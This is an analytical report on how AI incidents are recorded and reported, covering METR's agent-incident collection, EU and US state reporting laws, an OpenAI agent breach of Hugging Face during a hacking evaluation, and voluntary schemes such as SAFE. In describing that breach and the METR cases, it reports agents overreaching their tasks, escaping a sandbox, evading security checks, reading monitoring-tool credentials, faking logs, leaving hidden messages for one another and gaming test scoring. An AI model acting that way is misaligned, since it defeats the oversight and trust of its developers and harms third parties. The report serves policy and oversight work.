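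The OECD compares incidents with all AI news, which is the wrong denominator for this purpose. Its *AI Incidents* page refers to "an exponential increase in AI incidents", while the monitor's page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true. The share would fall if incidents became rarer, but it would also fall if newspapers printed more stories on other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

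Calculating a failure rate requires a known set of cases in which the failure could have occurred. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines such a set, 8,600 real transcripts from a public dataset of coding sessions. The result applies only to the kind of people whose sessions are in the dataset, but repeating the study with the same method could show whether agent misbehaviour was becoming more or less common in their sessions.

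### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which AI agents took actions clearly against the user's intention, whether or not anyone was harmed. METR gathered them for its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

Of the 44 cases in the collection, 20 came from that inside access. METR found 18 while testing models that the companies had shared, and companies passed on two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents. Three were in an OpenAI blog post and 21 in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes about a model's testing and behaviour. These 24 are public only because the developers chose to describe what they saw inside their own systems.

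METR grades each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. The tiers depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within its task. In the middle, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier.

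Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases.

Public databases can rarely support a finding that an agent knowingly exceeded its limits, because an investigator needs the agent's reasoning and tool calls to establish that. METR has published transcripts for the cases from its own tests. Its collection also includes harmless events that nobody outside would have noticed. This allowed METR to find that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Developers can act on that finding more easily than on a count of news stories.

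METR's finding about monitors is less reassuring than it looks. The collection contains no cases of an agent successfully erasing the evidence, but such cases would be much less likely to appear in it. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

The count of 44 also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic accounts for a large share of the public cases, but it may publish more detail than others, so its share is not evidence that its models behave worse. Many public descriptions are too short to grade with confidence.

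### The case for keeping public databases

The public databases are still useful. Their first purpose is to preserve a record of failures so that later developers can, in the AI Incident Database's words, "mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes". News sites delete pages, and companies have little reason to keep their old failures easy to find. Atherton's search in Kosovo distorted the quarterly count, but it also preserved local reports that foreign researchers would probably never have found.

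The databases can also show patterns when the causes are unknown. The May–July batch has 19 records of failures in legal filings, policy documents, journalism and similar formal texts, many of them invented citations or quotations. A law firm can require a lawyer to look up every cited case before filing, even if no one knows why the model invents cases. On a larger scale, OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) measures media coverage rather than the incidents themselves, sorting it into 14 themes and tracking which are gaining or losing attention.

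Public submissions also catch failures that companies' own systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly that a provider may hear of them only from the people affected.

The claim that public databases put pressure on firms is plausible but harder to establish. Sidhu and colleagues argue that better public detection pushes providers to keep up their monitoring and accountability. The databases do have an audience. MIT reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report and *TIME* have used its tracker's results, and McGregor writes that in one month users transferred enough data to download the whole AI Incident Database nearly 80,000 times, though he wonders how many of those users were AI agents. This evidence of use doesn't show that any firm fixed anything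 because of a record.

Companies have better information about their own failures than public databases do, and they have a commercial reason to collect it because it helps them improve their products. The AI Incident Database's slides, which NIST hosts, explain that collecting this data is politically difficult because it could be used against a company in a product-liability case. The slides suggest that governments, as large users of AI, have their own interest in collecting it. Operators of public databases can ask companies for the information but cannot require them to provide it.

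## Legal duties to report

Governments can compel companies to disclose information that the people who run public databases can only request. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring some AI companies to report certain failures to an authority. The laws are recent and require reports only in narrow circumstances. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether any of them applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

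### Who must report, and how soon

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties for providers, which are roughly the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

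Both duties depend on a "serious incident", which the Act defines mainly by harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote four kinds: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would make rights violations reportable only if they interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

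The Article 73 duty was due to start in August 2026, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, the National Law Review reported. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so companies will probably have little to report under it before those dates. Article 55 is already in force, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

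Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) but sets no fixed deadline. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which is not on the Act's own list of harms.

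In the United States the duties fall on "frontier developers", which California's SB 53 defines as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) repeats most of California's wording, but *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets a much shorter deadline. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that Illinois's SB 315 requires reports of the same events under an identical definition.

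| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
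| Recipient | National authorities | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority |
| Content | A detailed template, still in draft when the Commission consulted on it | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
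| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the EU penalties, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes those for general-purpose models. In California and New York, all frontier developers have the same duty to report, but under these provisions only "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

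The public may not hear about a reported incident, because California and New York exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. The state portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), also accepts confidential reports from members of the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review anyone else's.

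### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition that California, New York and Illinois share covers four kinds of event:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
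- **Deception:** a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

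Under this definition, a developer has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, however capable the model is. SB 53's section protecting whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so that stolen weights also count if they lead to property damage. An employee may therefore be able to raise an incident that the employer need not report.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

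Arnold and Llerena considered whether the breach met this definition in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed it. Only deception could apply, because the other three kinds of event require actual harm and the attack had injured nobody. Some press accounts omitted deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, described the duty as covering only events that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm.

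Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all three requirements of the deception category. They wrote before OpenAI and METR published their August findings, which change the assessment of at least one requirement.

**Deceptive techniques.** In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task. The August reports make this reading much harder to defend. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Inside OpenAI they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites METR's findings in reporting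 that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

METR found that the agents were preoccupied with the test's scoring program, so OpenAI could still argue that they were trying to fool that program and not the company's monitoring. That might explain some of the false logs, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the agents evaded security checks.

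The law excludes deception of the developer only if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception itself. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, which tests hacking. KQED concluded that the law expressly excludes the case because it happened during an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena consider it arguable that the deception fell outside the exclusion, and the law's wording supports them. A company could reply that it had switched off safeguards and asked its models to get around security, so some evasion was part of the exercise. That stretches the exclusion a long way, because OpenAI had not asked the agents to get around its own controls.

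Arnold and Llerena found that a material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to satisfy, because the breach did limited monetary damage and hurt nobody, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. But the requirement concerns risk, not damage already done. The breach involved an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, both of which the statute lists as routes to catastrophe. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which makes it less likely that the breach was a one-off accident.

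The argument against a duty to report is that the agents wanted help with a test, and nothing published shows an attempt at mass harm. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. After August, the case for a duty is stronger than Arnold and Llerena could have known, but it depends almost entirely on how a court or regulator interprets this last requirement.

California officials have taken the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow's view matters because his agency receives the reports, but he spoke more than two weeks before METR published its evidence of concealment. The agency later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company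 reportable", a statement about the law's general purpose that did not address the deception category. Only the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for a penalty, and he has announced an investigation into the hack.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In July, Wiener had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

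### The breach under EU law

In the EU, the dispute is mainly about which models the reporting duty covers. According to The Next Web, Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model it never released. The state laws have no such gap because they cover frontier models from training onwards. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, was already on the EU market, its part in the attack would give regulators a simpler argument that Article 55 applies.

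The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it applies, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. This is the closest to an official EU view so far, but it does not define an effect on the market, and the Commission has not announced a formal finding.

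The breach may also not have been severe enough to trigger the duty to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The agents stole credentials, data and code, and the closest harm on the Act's list is serious harm to property. The Code of Practice's category for cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but the Code is voluntary.

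Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. They argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's disclosure does not prove that it had to report, because a company that is unsure can file anyway. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

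A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a later-discovered incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. If a large developer with lawyers and direct contact with the regulator treats only some incidents as formally reportable, smaller companies will probably also find it difficult to judge which incidents they must report.

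The AI Office can follow up by requiring providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, and can evaluate a model itself if their answers are insufficient. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, including questions about security and monitoring. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts insufficient and asked both for more. SB 53's reporting provisions give Cal OES no comparable power, so it may not be able to get missing details when a report in California is incomplete.

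### Facts that only an investigation would supply

Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception category is circular. A developer must report an event only if it has certain features, but often nobody can tell whether it has them without first investigating, and reporting is meant to produce that information.

Suppose a monitor shows that an agent has reached the internet from a sealed test environment. To decide whether the law applies, staff must read enough transcripts to tell whether the agent was deceptive or only persistent, work out what the evaluation's designers meant to elicit, and then estimate whether the event shows an increased chance of a disaster. If they conclude that it does not, they file nothing, and the state cannot check their reasoning because it does not know about the event.

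OpenAI connected the July breach to its own agents on 20 July. If it discovered the incident that day, a report to California would have been due by 4 August. On 26 August, 22 days after that date, METR published its findings on how the agents behaved. OpenAI may have known some of these facts earlier, but outsiders could not check whether it had a duty to report until the deadline had passed.

California's reporting deadline adds to the difficulty because it runs from when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident". It is unclear whether discovering the event is enough, or whether the developer must also have discovered that it qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the developer must know that it qualifies, a slow analysis delays the duty to report, and a company that stops investigating may never have to report at all.

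New York's law partly addresses this, because its 72 hours can also start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company therefore cannot wait for its final conclusion, but the facts must still support a reasonable belief that every requirement is met. On 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped and attacked another company. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this supported a reasonable belief that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether it supported one about catastrophic risk is even more debatable.

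A trigger based on observable events would avoid most of the problem. Arnold and Llerena would let deception or loss of control trigger a report, but would not require either one. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, points to advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The US agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident also relies on observable events, since network logs may show on the first day that an agent breached a limit.

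OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since proposed an amendment to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face breach well, and staff could recognise such conduct without judging an agent's intentions. However, the quoted proposal would not require developers to report what the monitoring finds. Its definition of a serious incident would also exclude an attack confined to the developer's own systems, although OpenAI separately asks for stronger protection of those systems.

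### Cost, confidentiality and the number of reports

The law has good reasons to require reports for only a narrow set of incidents. Reports take staff time, often from the people who are still containing the incident. They can also reveal trade secrets or unfixed flaws, and California's legislature found that disclosing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response. One event may also trigger several reporting duties. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 addresses this risk of "reporting fatigue".

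A broad trigger could also overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. METR often caught agents cheating in its tests, so a rule that covered every deceptive act by a model would probably generate many reports of faked results. The state would learn little from most of them after the first few. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is vague, but it filters out such reports.

Arnold and Llerena reply that the threshold should depend on how much work the report takes. A report under SB 53 requires a date, a short description, a reason and a statement about internal use. A threshold of mass death or a billion dollars in damage makes little sense for such a light duty, because the government would already know about a disaster of that size. They would keep high thresholds for more demanding disclosures. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident, a company could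 send a simple notice first and a full report once the incident was over.

For less urgent events they favour periodic reports, which companies could aggregate and anonymise so that those that search hardest for problems do not suffer for finding them. California already requires something similar. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An event like the July breach might appear in these summaries even if it were not a critical safety incident. But the duty covers only assessments that a company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards for assessments, such a rule gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

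Their reply is persuasive on cost and fairly persuasive on confidentiality, since existing laws already keep the reports out of public-records requests. It is less complete on volume, because short reports are quick to write but someone with technical knowledge still has to read them, decide which ones matter and ask further questions. Arnold and Llerena accept that a report held by a state agency with limited authority brings most of the burden and little of the benefit. They want states to share what they learn with the federal government, which SB 53 permits for incident reports, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing information about internal use. They also want agencies to be able to revise the triggers by regulation, so that they could remove a type of event from the list once it was well understood.

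### When several companies' agents interact

All these laws require a company to report incidents involving its own model or system. This works when one agent fails on its own, but works badly when the failure arises between agents that belong to different companies.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple line from cause to harm. One of their counterexamples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, so an investigator looking for a faulty system would not find one. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and market value fell by nearly a trillion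 dollars within minutes.

Harm can also build up from acts that look innocent separately. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into small tasks and gave them to Anthropic's model Claude without the full context. They believe the attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because no single task was the incident.

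The state definition has the same weakness. Its deception category covers a model that deceives "its frontier developer". If an agent built on one company's model persuades a second company's agent to turn off a customer's security logging, the first agent has deceived another company's agent, not its own developer. The second agent followed a request and may have deceived nobody. Unless someone is injured or the losses are enormous, neither developer has a clear duty to report.

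Causation would be hard to establish too. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not contribute materially. In a chain of 20 agents, each developer could plausibly say that its own model made only a minor contribution. The billion-dollar threshold also applies to a single incident, so weeks of small, connected losses might meet it only if a regulator treats them as one event.

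The duty to report also does not fall on the party most likely to see the whole exchange between agents. Each developer may have records of its own agents' actions, while the operator of the platform where the agents meet may have the messages between them. California and New York require reports only from frontier developers, and Article 55 requires them only from model providers. A platform operator that is neither has no duty under these provisions to report a serious failure, even if it sees the failure develop.

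Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). They stored results, sent each other links and answers, and left clues for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents.

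The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. It was clear who should report, because all the agents appeared to come from the same company. If they had come in equal numbers from five companies, each company might have seen about 3,000 edits to an obscure website, and perhaps none would have recognized a serious incident.

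Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise failures that arise from interaction and harm that accumulates over many occurrences. The first change seems sound and would add little burden. The second could be much broader than they acknowledge, because they count propaganda repeated by AI models and the gradual distortion of people's decisions as cumulative harm. Companies could not easily tell when such harm had become reportable, and they would again file too many reports.

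They also asked for ways for outsiders to report. The AI Office has since opened three channels, which Help Net Security describes. One takes complaints from the public, but not about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Another takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider. The third is for companies that build systems on someone else's model. If thousands of agents overran a wiki and its owner wanted to complain that a model provider had failed to report it, none of these channels would fit well. In California, the owner could use the state portal, though Cal OES would not have to read the report.

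## Voluntary disclosure and confidential reporting

Legal reporting duties leave out most near misses and some real break-ins, so outsiders hear about those events largely when companies choose to disclose them. People who want to build channels for such disclosures often use the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential scheme that NASA runs for American aviation, as a starting point.

### Why pilots report themselves

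Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. He explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when he had been told to stay out. Nothing happened as a result, but he reported himself because the same confusion could have worse consequences for another pilot.

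The pilot also had something to gain by reporting. Anyone who files a report gives NASA their name along with the account. NASA returns the slip with the name on it as proof of filing, and removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report, according to *What the evidence list actually defines*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish. NASA has to return the slip first because it can't confirm who filed once the names are gone. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later pursues the pilot over the same event, the slip shows that he reported it, and the FAA waives the fine if he did so within 10 days. With some exceptions, the FAA also cannot use the report itself to penalize him.

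The FAA's waiver of penalties does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. It protects people who made an honest mistake that did not cause an accident. The FAA can still penalise people after a crash, so confidential reporting never replaced accountability for serious harm.

The reports go to NASA because it cannot penalise pilots and has no commercial stake in what a report contains. Another reason, according to Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. They also credit the FAA with involving the industry early in the system's design.

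The system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. But when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also with NASA as the recipient, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient is evidently not enough if companies have to opt in and see little benefit, and the AI channels also depend on companies opting in.

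### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine, rail and dams. They describe each system along seven dimensions: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They chose industries with well-established systems, so the study can show which features tend to go together, but not which of them make a system succeed.

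The table compares aviation with three AI channels on the dimensions above: the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement; the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an industry alliance proposed in August 2026; and the reporting steps in the US agencies' October 2026 guidance.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) | US practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning and prevention | Learning | Learning and government awareness |
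| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Six companies to one another | Members to SAFE, affected parties and the public | Organisations training or testing agents to NIST and the NSA, and to the public |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security | Security incidents involving AI | Agents breaching an operator's controls |
| Stage of risk | Hazards and near misses | Mostly flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and some near misses | Control incidents and near misses |
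| Compulsory? | No | No | Not to join, but members agree to report | No, apart from existing legal duties |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then stripped of names | Confidential among members | Confidential at first, with a later public report | Agencies would normally know the sender |
| Afterwards | Alerts, bulletins and a public database | Members may use the information only for listed safety purposes | Analysis and recommended controls | Public details "where appropriate" |

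The largest difference is that NASA takes reports from individuals, while the AI channels are built mainly for organisations. Suppose an engineer notices that an agent nearly got out of a badly configured sandbox, and her manager decides not to pursue it. A pilot in a similar position could report to NASA without asking the airline, but the engineer has no real equivalent. The EU's anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a model provider comes closest, but its reports go to the AI Office, which enforces the law.

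According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), outside researchers who find flaws in general-purpose models lack both legal protection and a system for passing their findings to everyone affected. The paper proposes a standard report form, contract language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and a central body to sort the reports and send them on. A flaw in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models, and reporting it only to that company doesn't alert the others.

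Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. AI companies compete in ways that discourage openness and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models and training data. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation incidents also stay within one industry, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in a hospital, a bank or a school.

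### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and avoid breaking competition law, which can treat an exchange of information between rivals as collusion.

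These limits make it easier for six competitors to talk, but they don't fit an agent's escape well. A company could report the event as a dangerous capability, since the agreement counts model autonomy as one. But if the main cause was a misconfigured network or a benchmark full of impossible tasks, the fault was in the company's testing, not the model. Another lab would want to know about such a fault, but none of the three categories clearly covers it.

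### SAFE: deadlines without immunity

SAFE is aimed much more directly at agents that break out. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed on 27 July 2026, published the draft for public comment a week later. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent and describes the aim as shared learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement".

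Members would report when an AI system gets into a third party's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", which applies even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule avoids a problem with California's law, under which staff may have to decide whether an agent was deceptive before they know whether to report the incident.

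The draft sets a series of deadlines:

- **As soon as possible:** tell the affected organisation.
- **72 hours:** tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE an initial confidential report.
- **30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report.
- **90 days:** give an update on repairs.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". These constraints are legitimate, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps others exploit it. But a company's lawyers can nearly always find a legal reason to wait, so it matters a great deal who decides whether a constraint applies.

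Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, among other records. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compares the harness to a flight recorder and wants outside security experts to have access to what it recorded. These records could give SAFE far better material than the public databases have.

The same records could also end up in court. SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's provision that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that a claimant's lawyer could demand the preserved evidence. This risk is real but easy to overstate, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant records anyway. SAFE adds to the risk by having the company write an account of its own failure before it fully understands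 what happened.

The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing information will be enough. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But companies developed that habit mostly by reporting attacks from outsiders, in which they were at least partly victims, whereas reporting that their own agent broke into somebody else's system means admitting fault. Nvidia also helped write the proposal, and the companies with the most to admit had not signed up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the alliance's more than 120 members when the draft came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

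In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE is best read as a detailed draft, and nobody yet knows whether companies would meet its deadlines.

SAFE may be most useful for near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that breaches get news coverage, but the public never hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. He adds that the usual system for reporting software flaws suits agents badly, because there may be no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it should not have had. That seems right when the behaviour comes from training, but less so when the agent exploited an ordinary flaw in someone's software, which the maker can fix.

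### The October 2026 guidance

According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies' guidance on control incidents ends with three steps on reporting. Organisations should meet their existing legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should also voluntarily give NIST and the NSA details of control incidents and near misses, and share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

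NIST is a useful counterpart to NASA because it is a public body with technical staff and no power to fine AI companies. Accascina's main complaint about SAFE is that it lacks any such intermediary and would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". But NIST could not offer a waiver like the FAA's. The FAA could waive fines because it imposed them, whereas voluntary guidance from NIST cannot bind a state attorney general or a customer who sues. The NSA's involvement may also deter foreign companies, which might not want to describe their security failures to an American intelligence agency.

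It is not entirely clear how voluntary the sharing is. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force considers reporting and fixing such incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The article mentions no deadline, penalty or method of checking. Companies now have a clearer idea of whom to contact, but little new reason to report if they would rather stay quiet.

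### How long companies take

People in the field have long supported disclosure in principle. In a 2023 survey, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues cite the survey in an early guide to AI incident reporting. When they compiled the guide, they knew of no major lab with a policy of reporting incidents this way.

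Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, has come closest to measuring current practice. It keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 the ledger held 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Manifold recorded the time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure and checked which facts the disclosure contained.

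The median delay was 70 days. Only about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%) came with a full account of the root cause, and about seven (12%) came with the exact model and version. Details of the harness and its settings, which an outsider would need to understand the cause, were also scarce.

Manifold benefits commercially if customers think that AI companies tell them too little, and someone had to judge what counted as a "full" account of a cause. The sample is a bigger problem. The ledger includes only incidents that someone made public, so events that companies never disclosed do not affect the median. An incident from September 2026 could appear by the end of October only if the company disclosed it within about two months, which also makes the typical delay look shorter. The July attack on Hugging Face had the opposite effect, because it led companies to search old logs, where they found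 events that were already months old. The 70-day figure therefore roughly describes the incidents that became public and does not estimate how long AI companies usually wait.

The median also combines the time taken to notice an event with the time taken to report it. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the ten-day delay came before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The UK AI Security Institute also disclosed its July runs fairly quickly, a week after noticing the behaviour.

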